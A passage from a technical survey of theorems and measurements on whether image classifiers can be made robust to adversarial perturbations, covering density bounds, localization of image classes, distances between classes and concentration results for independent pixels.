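The theorem gives a nontrivial guarantee only when U_c is below 2πε·exp(πε²). The table lists this limit for some typical changes to an image. Its last column gives the n-th root of the limit, which is the equivalent factor for each of the n pixel values.

| Setting | ℓ2 size ε | Largest useful U_c | The same, as a factor per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.9 | 1.0006 |
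| CIFAR-10, 8/255 on every value | 1.74 | 146,000 | 1.0039 |
| 224 × 224 colour picture, ℓ2 change of 10 | 10 | 10¹³⁸ | 1.0021 |
| 400 × 400 colour picture, MSE of 10⁻⁴ | 6.9 | 10⁶⁷ | 1.0003 |

A class spread evenly over the part of the cube where three particular pixel values are above ½ exceeds the limit in the first row, because that part has a volume of 1/8, which makes U_c 8. A density that rises by a factor of only 1.01 for each of 150,528 pixel values easily exceeds even the limit of 10¹³⁸.

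If U_c grows like Kⁿ for some constant K, the theorem needs an ε of about √(ln K/π) times the cube's diameter, √n. At K = 23 this reaches the full diameter, and for larger K no possible change is large enough for the guarantee to be meaningful. Shafahi and colleagues also proved a weaker theorem that leads to the same threshold. It guarantees a single vulnerable point in a class instead of a large share of the class. With ε equal to the full diameter, it applies to any class that fills at least a small cube with sides of about 0.043, or 1/23. They note that a guarantee at this distance does not mean that adversarial examples are close.

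Since U_c is the highest density anywhere, a tiny spike in the distribution can make it enormous. But the same argument can be applied after setting aside the share b of the class where the density is highest. The remaining images have a lower density limit, and leaving out the others reduces the guaranteed share by at most b. A class can avoid the guarantee entirely only if a substantial part of its images lies where the density is very high.

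### Why photographs have high densities

U_c can equal 1 only if all pixel values are independent and uniformly distributed, which would make every image random noise. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, and this alone makes the density very high. Suppose each pixel value in a class of grey-scale images, read row by row, is within 0.05 of the one before it. The first value can be anything, but each later one must fall in a window at most 0.1 wide. The class then fits in a volume of at most 0.1ⁿ⁻¹, so its density must reach at least 10ⁿ⁻¹ somewhere, and the theorem needs an ε of about 0.86√n. Real photographs break this rule at edges, where neighbouring values jump, but most neighbouring pixels are not at edges.

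Generative models, which learn a distribution from example images, can be used to estimate the size of this effect. Researchers often score such a model by how much probability it assigns to test images, expressed in bits per pixel value. An uncompressed 8-bit image takes 8 bits per value to store, while a model that scores 2.5 could in principle compress photographs to 2.5 bits per value on average. No model's average score can be lower than the entropy of the true distribution, so every score is an upper limit on that entropy, apart from sampling error in the test images.

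*Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (Shen, Gan and Ling, 2025) reports a score of 2.50 on CIFAR-10 and scores between 2.59 and 3.01 on ImageNet pictures reduced to three sizes. These scores can be converted into densities. Because 8-bit images occupy finitely many points of the cube, they have no density until noise is added. The usual method, which the paper describes, is to add uniform noise one grey level wide to every value. Per pixel value, the average base-2 logarithm of the density is then 8 minus the entropy. A score of 2.50 therefore implies at least 5.5 bits per value, or a density of 2^(5.5n), about 45ⁿ.

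| Images | Bits per pixel value | Density, as a factor per pixel value (at least) | ε the theorem needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.50 | 45 | 1.10√n |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | 3.01 | 32 | 1.05√n |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 2.91 | 34 | 1.06√n |
| ImageNet, 128 × 128 | 2.59 | 43 | 1.09√n |

In every row the required distance is longer than the cube's diameter. The scores are for whole datasets, but splitting a dataset into classes can only lower the entropy on average, so at least one class in each dataset is as dense as the table shows. The scores are averages over test photographs, so they cannot be due to a few unusual images. On ImageNet the density per pixel value also rises with resolution, probably because neighbouring pixels are more alike in larger pictures. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volumes of image classes directly and also found densities that grow exponentially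 with n.

The theorem therefore does not guarantee that photographs with this small amount of noise added have adversarial examples, though they may still have them. When Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by copying each pixel into a block of identical ones, U_c rose sharply, but the best robustness any classifier could reach stayed the same relative to the size of the image.

### Thickening the data with noise

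Natural images may lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the cube, like a sheet of paper in a room. Such a surface has no volume, so U_c is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues reply that adding uniform noise to each pixel thickens the data so that they fill a positive volume and the theorem applies to them. An attacker can then reach an adversarial example by first adding the noise and then making the change that the theorem guarantees. The researchers point out that practical attacks also often begin with a small random step.

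They don't calculate how large the second step must be. Suppose the noise on each value is independent and uniform between −8/255 and 8/255, the usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, and that no original value is within 8/255 of pure black or white, so the noisy images stay inside the cube. The noise on one value has a density of 255/16, or about 15.9, so the noise on all n values has a density of about 15.9ⁿ. The density of the noisy images is a weighted average of copies of this density, each centred on a different image, so it can't exceed that value, whatever the images are.

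With U_c = 15.9ⁿ, the theorem requires an ε of about 0.94√n. For CIFAR-10 this is 52, while the cube's diameter is 55.4 and the noise has a length of only about 1.0. If some pixel values are close to black or white, the cube must be enlarged to hold the noisy images, and the required ε is then slightly larger than the original cube's diameter.

The noise guarantees only an upper limit on U_c. The true value could be much lower if the images were well spread out, because the noisy copies of different images would then spread the probability over more volume. But only an enormous number of images would make much difference. If a class consisted of M equally likely images, U_c would be at least 15.9ⁿ/M. Even with M = 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the theorem would require an ε of at least 44 on CIFAR-10, which is 80% of the cube's diameter.

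Generative model scores give a more realistic estimate. The entropy of a noisy image is at most the entropy of the image plus that of the noise, so a score of 2.50 bits per value for CIFAR-10 images implies that the density of the thickened data is at least about 2.8ⁿ. The theorem then needs an ε of at least 0.57√n, or 32, and the true requirement lies between 32 and 52. Even 32 is far above the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

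More noise lowers the upper limit on U_c, but a useful guarantee would need so much noise that the picture disappears. Guaranteeing an ε no larger than a tenth of the diameter would take noise of ±0.48, enough to turn a mid-grey pixel almost black or almost white. The thickening argument does show that the lack of a density is no obstacle in principle, but the distances it yields are nearly as long as the cube is wide.

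### Half the cube, and the option not to answer

The theorem also requires that the classifier assign at most half of the cube to the class. As on the sphere, at most one class can exceed this limit, but it may be the class of interest. If a classifier labels all images of random noise "frog", that class fills more than half of the cube, and the theorem does not apply to pictures of frogs, however many other classes there are.

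A related way to get around the guarantee is to let the classifier answer "don't know", so that it could label only a small part of the cube and refuse the rest. Shafahi and colleagues say this may avoid adversarial examples in the strict sense, but an attacker could still do damage by pushing images into the "don't know" region. In the proof, that region is part of the cube outside class c, so the guarantee still holds if a refusal counts as a failure. A refusal may not count as a failure for a spam filter or a medical scanner that passes doubtful cases to a person.

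Allowing a classifier to reject inputs adds little robustness, even when rejections are harmless. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, studied such classifiers, called detectors. A detector is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the clean image correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered image within ε. Tramèr showed how to turn any such detector into an ordinary classifier that is robust on the same image at distance ε/2.

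Given an altered image, the new classifier runs the detector on it and returns the detector's label if the detector accepts the image. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches within ε/2 of the image for a point that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that point. The search always succeeds, because the clean image is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any point it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the clean image, so the detector's label for that point must be right.

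The search would take far too long in practice, but inevitability theorems cover every classifier, however slow, so a limit on classifiers at distance ε/2 is also a limit on detectors at distance ε. For evenly spread classes, the cube theorem leaves at most 0.7% of points safe from changes of length 1, so a detector can protect at most 0.7% from changes of length 2. One class may again be exempt. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error here, so a detector can't succeed by rejecting everything.

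Tramèr also used the result to check published claims about 14 detection defences. For 12 of them, the reported robustness would have implied a classifier far better than any known at the time.

The volume of the regions matters again for targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to this case by assuming that every region has a volume of at least V₀, a constant that does not shrink as n grows. Expanding the target region by a distance of √(ln(1/V₀)/π) makes it fill half the cube, and the original argument then applies. For V₀ = 0.001, this distance is about 1.5 in any dimension, so it becomes negligible relative to the cube's diameter as n grows. They defend the assumption by noting that the average region among m classes has volume 1/m, but one region could still be tiny. An accurate classifier could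 give "cat" an exponentially small region, since photographs of cats may fit inside one. The extension also keeps the factor U_c, so it is no more informative about photographs than the original theorem.

### Small changes to every pixel

The theorem for ℓ∞ has the same formula as the one for ℓ2, even though an ℓ∞ budget of ε lets the attacker change an image far more than an ℓ2 budget of the same size. At ε = 8/255, the formula gives −4.1 even for U_c = 1.

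Part of this comes from the tail estimate, which is poor for small ε. Without it, the proof shows that at least 53.1% of an evenly spread class is mislabelled or vulnerable at 8/255. Since at least 50% is mislabelled even without an attack, the proof guarantees only about three percentage points from the attack.

A better proof cannot remove this weakness, because some classifiers really are that hard to attack in ℓ∞. One example is a classifier that only checks whether a single pixel value is above ½. Changing the other 3,071 values has no effect, and changing that value by 8/255 moves just 3.1% of the cube across the boundary. A classifier that uses the average of all the values is far easier to attack, because shifting every value by 8/255 in the same direction changes its output for all but about one point in a billion. A theorem about every classifier has to cover the single-pixel classifier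 too, even though nobody would use it to recognise photographs.

Shafahi and colleagues suggest that smaller regions may strengthen the guarantee. With 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, at least one region fills no more than a thousandth of the cube. In a region of exactly that size, at least 23% of the volume lies within 8/255 of the region's edge. If a class were spread evenly over that region, at least 23% of its images would be that close to the edge, but photographs are not spread evenly.

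### Counting every possible picture

Dai and Gifford (2021) avoid densities by working directly with digital images, whose pixel values come from a finite list of levels. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* was later published as *Fundamental limits on the robustness of image classifiers*. Its theorem covers every classifier and makes no assumption about how images are distributed. It concerns any class (all the images to which the classifier gives a particular label) that contains at least one image and at most half of all possible images.

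For any c > 0, the share of such a class that can withstand every change to 2 + c√n values is less than 2·exp(−2c²). Setting c = 1.63 puts that share below 1%, so an attacker who may change 92 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can move more than 99% of the images in the class out of it. If altering a whole pixel counts as one change, 54 of the 1,024 pixels are enough.

To prove this, Dai and Gifford treat the possible images as the points of a network and link two images if they differ in exactly one value. A theorem that L. H. Harper published in 1999 gives a minimum for how fast a set of points in such a network grows when one repeatedly adds all its neighbours. The proof applies this theorem to the images in the class that withstand every change to 2 + c√n values. After that many rounds of adding neighbours, the expanded set must still lie inside the class, because the original images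 withstand all of those changes. If the original set made up at least a fraction 2·exp(−2c²) of the class, Harper's theorem would make the expanded set larger than the class, which is impossible.

The order of √n cannot be improved, because a classifier that compares the sum of all the values with n/2 keeps a fixed share of one class safe against a number of changes proportional to √n. For ℓ2 distance, finer grey levels reduce robustness. With 8-bit values, a perturbation of length 3.7 is enough to move 99% of a class of CIFAR-10-sized images into another class. As the number of levels grows indefinitely, the length needed falls to about 3.3 for images of any size.

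In the published abstract, this becomes a claim about "all but a tiny fraction of images in any image class". The claim is correct, but "images" here means all possible grids of pixel values, counted equally. There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ CIFAR-10-sized grids. At 2.50 bits per value, there are roughly 10²³¹² photographs like those in CIFAR-10. If a classifier labels a tenth of all grids "cat", cat photographs make up a vanishingly small fraction of that class, and all of them could fall in the 1% that the theorem leaves out. The other 99%, whose label a small change can flip, would then be static labeled "cat".

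Because large classes consist mostly of noise, Dai and Gifford call a class "interesting" only if it contains at most half of all images. That condition excludes at most one class and leaves plenty of noise in the others. A classifier could label far fewer grids "cat", but to be robust it would still have to give that label to slightly altered cat photographs, which vastly outnumber the originals.

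Dai and Gifford also apply the theorem to a person who labels images on a screen, giving no label to those that look like static. At least half of all grids get no label, so the labelled ones form an interesting class, and small changes can make most of them meaningless. Dai and Gifford connect this with line drawings, which alter few pixels but carry a clear meaning, and give the example of a parachute drawn over static. Here too, "most" means most of the grids that a person could label. For every clear photograph there are immensely many noisy versions that a person can only just recognise, and these make up most of the labelled grids. A small change can easily make such a picture unrecognisable, but it does not follow that a clear photograph is equally fragile.

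## Image classes that occupy little volume and lie apart

Photographs are too dense for the cube theorem to guarantee adversarial examples, but that does not prove that a robust classifier exists. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, looked for properties of data that determine whether one exists, because people easily recognise slightly altered photographs even though the inevitability theorems seem to rule this out. They proved that a robust classifier can exist only if the data occupy very little volume, and that one does exist if the classes also lie far enough apart.

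### Localization

A class is localized if most of its probability lies in a set of exponentially small volume. More exactly, some set S must contain at least 1 − δ of the class's probability and have volume at most C·exp(−an), where n is the number of dimensions and C, a and δ are constants. Pal and colleagues call this property "concentration". Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues renamed it to avoid confusion with concentration of measure.

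The first theorem concerns data in a ball of radius 1, at least ε from the ball's edge. A classifier's robust error is the share of inputs that it mislabels, either unchanged or after some change of ℓ2 length up to ε. If the robust error is at most δ, then at least one class is localized, with a = ε and C equal to the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. If the K classes are equally common, every class is localized, but up to a fraction Kδ of each class may lie outside its small set.

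The proof starts from a class whose own robust error is at most δ. There must be one, because the average over classes is at most δ. Let A be the classifier's region for this class, and let the core of A be the points that stay inside A under every change of length up to ε. At least 1 − δ of the class lies in the core. Adding a ball of radius ε around every point of the core gives a set that still fits inside A. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a classical result about the volume of such sums, then gives

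vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ vol(core)^(1/n) + ε · vol(unit ball)^(1/n).

Since A lies inside the unit ball, its volume is no larger than the ball's. The core therefore has volume at most (1 − ε)ⁿ · vol(A), which is less than exp(−εn) · vol(A).

This condition is weaker than it looks. Data that stay ε away from the edge of the ball must lie in a smaller ball with only (1 − ε)ⁿ of the volume, so every class is localized regardless of the classifier. The theorem improves on this only by replacing the volume of the whole ball with the volume of A, which may be half as large. It adds nothing when A is the entire ball. This happens in an example from the paper, where 95% of the pictures show dogs and a classifier that always answers "dog" has a robust error of 5%.

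The proof of the cube theorem gives a condition that is easier to apply to images. If a region fills at most half of the cube, the part that is safe from changes of length ε has volume at most 1 − Φ(√(2π)·ε). A classifier can therefore protect nearly all of a class only if nearly all of that class fits within a set of this volume. For ε = 0.5, the usual value for CIFAR-10, the limit is about 10% of the cube, and any realistic class of photographs occupies far less.

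### Why the classes must also lie apart

Localization does not guarantee a robust classifier, because several classes may occupy the same small set. For example, photographs taken on Mondays and photographs taken on Tuesdays would both be localized classes, but no classifier could reliably tell them apart, even without an attacker.

Pal and colleagues therefore define strong localization. Each class k must have a set S_k that contains at least a share 1 − δ of the class, and at most a share γ of the class may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Their second theorem states that if these conditions hold, some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ at distance ε.

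The classifier gives label k to every point within ε of S_k, except points that are also within ε of another class's set. The remaining points can have any label. An image in S_k that is more than 2ε from all the other sets keeps label k after any change of length up to ε, because it is still within ε of S_k and more than ε from the others. Only images of class k that lie outside S_k or within 2ε of another set can be misclassified after such a change, and together they make up at most δ + γ of the class.

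The distance between the classes makes the classifier robust. The argument doesn't use the volume of S_k, and the formal definition of strong localization doesn't limit it. Pal and colleagues thought a different construction might need a gap of only ε, but in general this is impossible. If two images from different classes are 1.5ε apart, the point halfway between them is within ε of both. Whatever label the classifier gives that point, at least one of the two images is vulnerable.

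The classes may cross, as long as few images lie near the crossing. In another of their examples, the data fill two thin slabs in a cube that runs from −1 to 1 in every direction. The first coordinate is always close to zero in class 1, and the second coordinate is always close to zero in class 2. If the slabs are 0.01 thick and ε is 0.01, some classifier has a robust error of at most 2.5%. Each slab takes up 0.5% of the cube's volume however many dimensions the cube has, so this share does not shrink exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. The theorem that requires localization does not apply here, because the data reach the edge of the cube.

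### A robust classifier for a class of infinite density

Pal and colleagues also constructed an example on the unit sphere for which the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing. The points of class 1 surround a pole P, and their distance from P along the surface is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1. Class 2 is uniformly distributed over the rest of the sphere, and the two classes are equally common.

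In high dimensions, a sphere has far less surface close to the pole P than slightly farther away. The points at distance d from P form a ring whose size is proportional to sin^(n−2)(d). For every distance up to 0.1 to be equally likely, the density must be proportional to 1/sin^(n−2)(d), which is infinite at P. Excluding the points nearest P would not make the theorem useful here, because with n = 100 the density even at the outer edge of class 1 is more than 10⁹⁸ times the uniform density.

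The classifier in the paper labels a point "class 1" if it is within 0.1 of the pole. A move of length ε can change the label of any class 1 point within ε of the boundary of this region. A move of 0.01 can therefore change the labels of 10% of class 1 points, and a move of 0.1 can change them all. Only a negligible fraction of class 2 points are close enough to the boundary to be affected.

Placing the boundary farther from the pole gives much better protection. With n = 100 and the boundary 0.7 from the pole, every point in class 1 stays correctly classified after any move of up to 0.6. So does more than 99.5% of class 2, since nearly all of the sphere is more than 1.3 from the pole. Class 2 is spread almost evenly, but the inevitability theorem does not apply to it because its region covers more than half of the sphere.

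In slides for a talk on the paper, Pal and colleagues called impossibility results "vacuous for natural data-distributions". They are more cautious in the paper, where they suggest that image distributions "might be" localized. They infer this from the existence of robust classifiers, such as people, and do not measure the volume of any image class.

### Measuring the volume of image classes

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tried to measure it on three datasets at several resolutions. VegSeed has 300 photographs of each of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 has 500 of each of 30 dishes. ResynthDB contains pictures made by ten AI image generators, and the task is to identify which generator made each picture.

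For each class, they computed the principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the images vary most, next most and so on. They then fitted a box around the images with its sides along these directions. Each side runs from the lowest to the highest value found in that direction, and multiplying the lengths of the sides gives the volume. They reported the exponent

λ = −ln(volume)/n,

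so the volume is exp(−λn), and a larger λ means a smaller box. They also fitted boxes to random samples of 35,000 images from each whole dataset.

| Box fitted to | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average over classes | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| VegSeed, all classes together | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Food-30, average over classes | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
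| Food-30, all classes together | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB, average over classes | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| ResynthDB, all classes together | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

A class confined to a box of volume exp(−λn) must have a density of at least exp(λn) somewhere. With λ = 0.80 and n = 3,072, that is about 10¹⁰⁶⁷. At this density, the cube theorem guarantees nothing until πε² is about 2,450, which means an ε of about 28, or half the cube's diameter of 55.4. Moving an image that far gives an MSE of about 0.25, while the attacks in the same study typically needed 10⁻⁴ or less. For the average VegSeed class at 96 × 96, the theorem guarantees nothing until ε is 96% of the diameter.

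Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues replace the theorem's density bound U_c with 1/volume. U_c may be higher than 1/volume, so the resulting formula is not a valid lower bound on vulnerability. Their conclusion is still correct, because a higher density would only weaken the theorem's guarantee.

Most of the localization is shared by all the images in a dataset. At 96 × 96, the exponent for each whole dataset is 79% to 91% of the average exponent for its classes. This shared localization makes the cube theorem uninformative but does not help a classifier tell the classes apart.

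### How reliable the volume estimates are

The 300 photographs in a VegSeed class differ from their average in at most 299 independent directions. At 32 × 32, images have 3,072 dimensions, so a box around the photographs would have no width in at least 2,773 directions, and no volume. To give the box volume, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues added copies made by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals, until each class had at least 30,000 images. The volume therefore depends heavily on the choice of alterations. The researchers say they used the copies to make the calculation possible, not to represent the true distribution of the class.

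At 96 × 96, there are also barely more images than dimensions (n = 27,648). With so few images, the box comes out too thin in the directions of least variation. For a class of 30,000 independent draws from a Gaussian, this effect would add about 0.03 to λ at 32 × 32 and 0.39 at 96 × 96. That would account for about a sixth of the rise in the average for VegSeed. The effect on the real data may be larger, because 100 altered copies of one photograph contain less information than 100 separate photographs.

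The box may also leave out most of the class, even though it contains every sampled image. If the images are independent draws, as before, a new image has a 2 in 30,001 chance of falling outside the box in any particular direction. If the directions are also independent of each other, nearly a fifth of new images fall outside the box at 32 × 32. At 96 × 96, 84% do, so the box does not show that the class is localized at that size.

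A larger box could include the missing images and still have a tiny volume. Doubling every side lowers λ by ln 2, or 0.69. For VegSeed at 32 × 32, this would leave λ at about 0.11, and the cube theorem would still need an ε of about 10, which is 20 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

The box estimates also err in the other direction, because a class need not fill its box. The generative-model scores for CIFAR-10 give a λ of about 3.8, well above any of the box estimates at the same resolution. For ImageNet, the λ from these scores rises much more slowly with resolution than the box estimates do, from about 3.5 at 32 × 32 to 3.8 at 128 × 128. The two sets of estimates use different photographs, but the comparison suggests that much of the steep rise in the table comes from the box method. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that volume may shrink faster than exponentially as n grows, but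 their data are too weak to establish that. The evidence that image classes are localized is much stronger, because two unrelated methods support it.

### Distances between image classes

Strong localization also requires the classes to lie apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured this separation in four datasets. For every training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distances they found.

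| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual attack budget | Training distance as a multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |

The SVHN figures leave out three of the 73,257 training images. Two are copies of the same picture with different labels, and the third is very noisy. Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes, had three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images.

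In each dataset, the smallest distance between images from different classes is at least three times the attack budget. Yang and colleagues proved that twice the budget is enough for a robust classifier to exist. Suppose that any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and that the classifier chooses the class of the nearest image. An image starts at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. A change shorter than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so its label stays the same. This is the special case of Pal and colleagues' second theorem where δ and γ are zero, and it does not involve volume either.

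The same holds for ℓ2 distance. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, found that the closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are 2.83 apart, more than five times the usual budget of 0.5. For CIFAR-100, they report a smallest ℓ2 distance of 0, so the same image must appear under two labels. But they also report a smallest ℓ∞ distance of 0.067, which is impossible if the training set contains such a pair.

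The distance between classes is a poor guide to how robust a trained network will be. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compared altered versions of MNIST and found that networks were generally more accurate under attack when the classes were farther apart. But networks trained on a smoothed version were less robust than networks trained on the original digits or on a black-and-white version, even when the distances between classes were the same.

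### Matching images across classes

The smallest distance between classes is a fragile measure, because one mislabelled duplicate can reduce it to zero. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) takes the whole of each class into account by using optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another.

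Suppose two classes are equally common. If an image from one class is within 2ε of an image from the other, an attacker can move both to the same point, where any classifier must get at least one of them wrong. Let m be the largest share of each class that can be paired with images from the other, using each image only once and allowing only pairs within 2ε. Every classifier then has a robust error of at least m/2. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that some classifier achieves exactly m/2. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, gave a simpler proof of the same result. For a finite dataset, finding m is a standard matching problem.

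Two Gaussian distributions show why this is better than measuring the smallest distance between classes. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and their centres are 10 apart. Their densities are positive everywhere, so there is no gap between the classes. Yet hardly any of either class's probability lies near or past the midpoint between the centres, so the lowest possible robust error is small. By the formula of Bhagoji and colleagues, it is Φ(ε − 5), which is about 3 in 10 million without an attack and 0.13% when ε = 2.

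Bhagoji and colleagues computed the bound for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and compared it with the errors of networks trained to resist attacks. The networks' errors exceeded the bound, and the gap widened as the budget grew, especially on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues report that the bound is zero at typical budgets, and cite this as further evidence that robustness and accuracy are compatible. But the bound is always zero when 2ε is less than the smallest distance between the classes, so this is not independent evidence. Park and colleagues' figures imply that the bound for the CIFAR-10 training images is zero for any ℓ2 budget below 1.4 and any ℓ∞ budget below about 27/255. In their tests at 8/255, a network trained with their method mislabelled 42% of CIFAR-10 test images under attack.

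With more than two classes, considering only pairs of images can underestimate the minimum error. Suppose an attacker can move three images from three different classes to a single point. If we consider only pairs, a classifier that answers at random could be right half the time on each image, which gives a lower bound of 50% on the average error. But its probabilities of being right on each of the three images can add up to at most 1, so the true minimum is 67%.

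*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) describes a way to compute the exact minimum by imposing such a limit on every group of classes. This takes a lot of computation when there are many classes, so one can use only the limits on small groups. Leaving out limits can only lower the computed minimum, so the result is still a valid lower bound on error. The paper also extends the method from counting mistakes to cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimize during training.

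### What finite samples can show

All of these distances and bounds come from finite samples, and samples from two classes can be far apart even when the classes themselves are not. Suppose we scatter 50,000 points at random in a 3,072-dimensional unit cube and label each by a coin toss. The two classes have the same distribution, yet the closest two points with different labels will be about 21 apart, which is 42 times the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10. The theorem of Yang and colleagues would provide a perfectly robust classifier for these 50,000 points, but like any classifier, it would label only half of new points correctly on average.

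CIFAR-10 has the same problem to some degree, although photographs are not random points. Park and colleagues gave each test image the label of the nearest training image. This was right for only 35% of CIFAR-10 test images by ℓ2 distance and 18% by ℓ∞ distance, while guessing would be right for 10%. The training images are evidently too sparse to show where one class ends and another begins. MNIST is better covered, since the same rule was right for 97% of digits by ℓ2 distance. These results don't establish Park and colleagues' conclusion that a conflict between robustness and accuracy is built into the images themselves, because the rule may make poor use of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. An ordinary network in the same study labelled 96% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly without an attack.

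Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements concern samples and their theorem concerns distributions. They argue that any images where the classes come close must be rare, because none turned up in the test sets. But the coin-toss example would pass this check too, since new random points would also be far from all the old ones. Their argument does support the narrower claim that some classifier is accurate and robust on these particular test images. Pal and colleagues raise the same objection to the transport bounds. They applied their own second theorem to the CIFAR-10 test set, but warn that the result holds only for those images.

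Pydi and Jog repeated their calculation on datasets enlarged with altered copies of the images. These copies add examples close to the existing images, but they cannot add images unlike any in the original dataset.

A sample can still provide evidence that robustness is impossible. The best classifier for a sample can fit its chance features, so its robust error on that sample is, on average, no higher than the lowest error achievable on the whole distribution. Some error on the distribution is therefore probably unavoidable if the transport bound is clearly above zero on a large sample. If the bound is zero, as it is for CIFAR-10 at the usual budgets, the lowest error on the distribution could have any value.

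The best argument that image classes lie apart rests on people's judgements rather than on samples. Pal and colleagues point out that a small change to a picture of a dog is unlikely to turn it into a picture of a cat. If a clear picture of a dog and a clear picture of a cat differed by no more than 16/255 in any pixel value, they would look almost the same, and people could hardly be confident that one was a dog and the other a cat. So if people's confident judgements define the classes, clear pictures from different classes must differ by more than 16/255 in at least one pixel value. By the second theorem, some classifier would then be robust on these pictures at 8/255. The argument doesn't cover ambiguous pictures, and Pal and colleagues did not estimate how common these are. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it generally intractable to check whether real image classes are strongly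 localized.

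## Independent pixels and correlated pixels

Photographs are too dense for the cube theorem partly because neighbouring pixels have similar values. Two other theorems put no limit on the density bound U_c, but require the pixels to be independent, so that the values of some give no information about the rest. Diochnos and colleagues proved the first for pictures in which each pixel is black or white with equal probability. Mahloujifar and colleagues extended it to every product measure, in which the pixels are still independent but each can have its own distribution, however uneven.

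Both theorems use ℓ0 distance, the number of values an attacker changes, and apply only to classifiers that make mistakes.

### Coin-toss pictures

If a coin toss makes each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST-sized picture black or white, the number of white pixels averages 392, with a standard deviation of 14. L. H. Harper proved in 1966 that, among sets containing a given number of such pictures, the one that grows slowest as nearby pictures are added consists of all pictures with fewer than some number of white pixels. About 1% of pictures have fewer than 360 white pixels, and about 99% have fewer than 425. If a classifier mislabels only the darkest 1%, an attacker who may blacken 65 pixels can move 99% of all pictures into the error set. No other error set of the same size would require the attacker to change more pixels.

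For large n, Diochnos and colleagues put this budget at 2.34√n changes, and their calculations for n = 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 match this figure. The average distance from a random picture to the nearest error is at most half that, 1.17√n, or about 33 pixels for n = 784.

### The budget for any product measure

For other product measures, the budget follows from McDiarmid's inequality. Let f(x) be the number of values an attacker must change to move the input x into the error set, and let a be the average of f. Changing one value of x changes f by at most 1. For functions like this, McDiarmid's inequality states that, if the n values are independent,

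P(f ≤ a − t) ≤ exp(−2t²/n),

and the same limit applies to P(f ≥ a + t).

The function f is zero exactly on the error set, which has probability μ. Setting t = a therefore gives μ ≤ exp(−2a²/n), so the average distance a is at most √(n·ln(1/μ)/2). The limit on large values of f then shows that at most a fraction γ of inputs are farther than √(n·ln(1/γ)/2) beyond the average. An attacker can therefore reach an error from all but a fraction γ of inputs by changing at most

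√(n·ln(1/μ)/2) + √(n·ln(1/γ)/2)

values. Diochnos and colleagues derived the same formula for coin-toss pictures. With μ = γ = 1%, it comes to 3.03√n.

| Picture | n | Values to change | Share of all values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 85 | 10.8% |
| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 168 | 5.5% |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 1,180 | 0.8% |

A lower error rate makes little difference. For the 32 × 32 picture, reducing the error rate to one in a billion raises the budget only from 168 to 263.

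These changes can be easy to see, because an attacker may set each chosen value to anything. In a 28 × 28 picture, 85 pixels can form a line three pixels wide from top to bottom. In the largest picture, changing 1,180 values can repaint a square of almost 20 × 20 pixels.

Independence alone does not guarantee errors within a small ℓ2 distance. Any two different coin-toss pictures are at least 1 apart in ℓ2, because at least one pixel is black in one and white in the other. A classifier that first rounds every value to black or white is therefore unaffected by any change with an ℓ2 size below 0.5. It may misclassify 1% of pictures, and nearly every picture may be within 65 pixel changes of an error, but no attack that small can exploit those errors.

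### Lévy families

Mahloujifar and colleagues obtained the product-measure result from a more general theorem about normal Lévy families. A normal Lévy family is a sequence of distributions, one for each n, whose concentration functions satisfy

α(b) ≤ k₁·exp(−k₂b²n)

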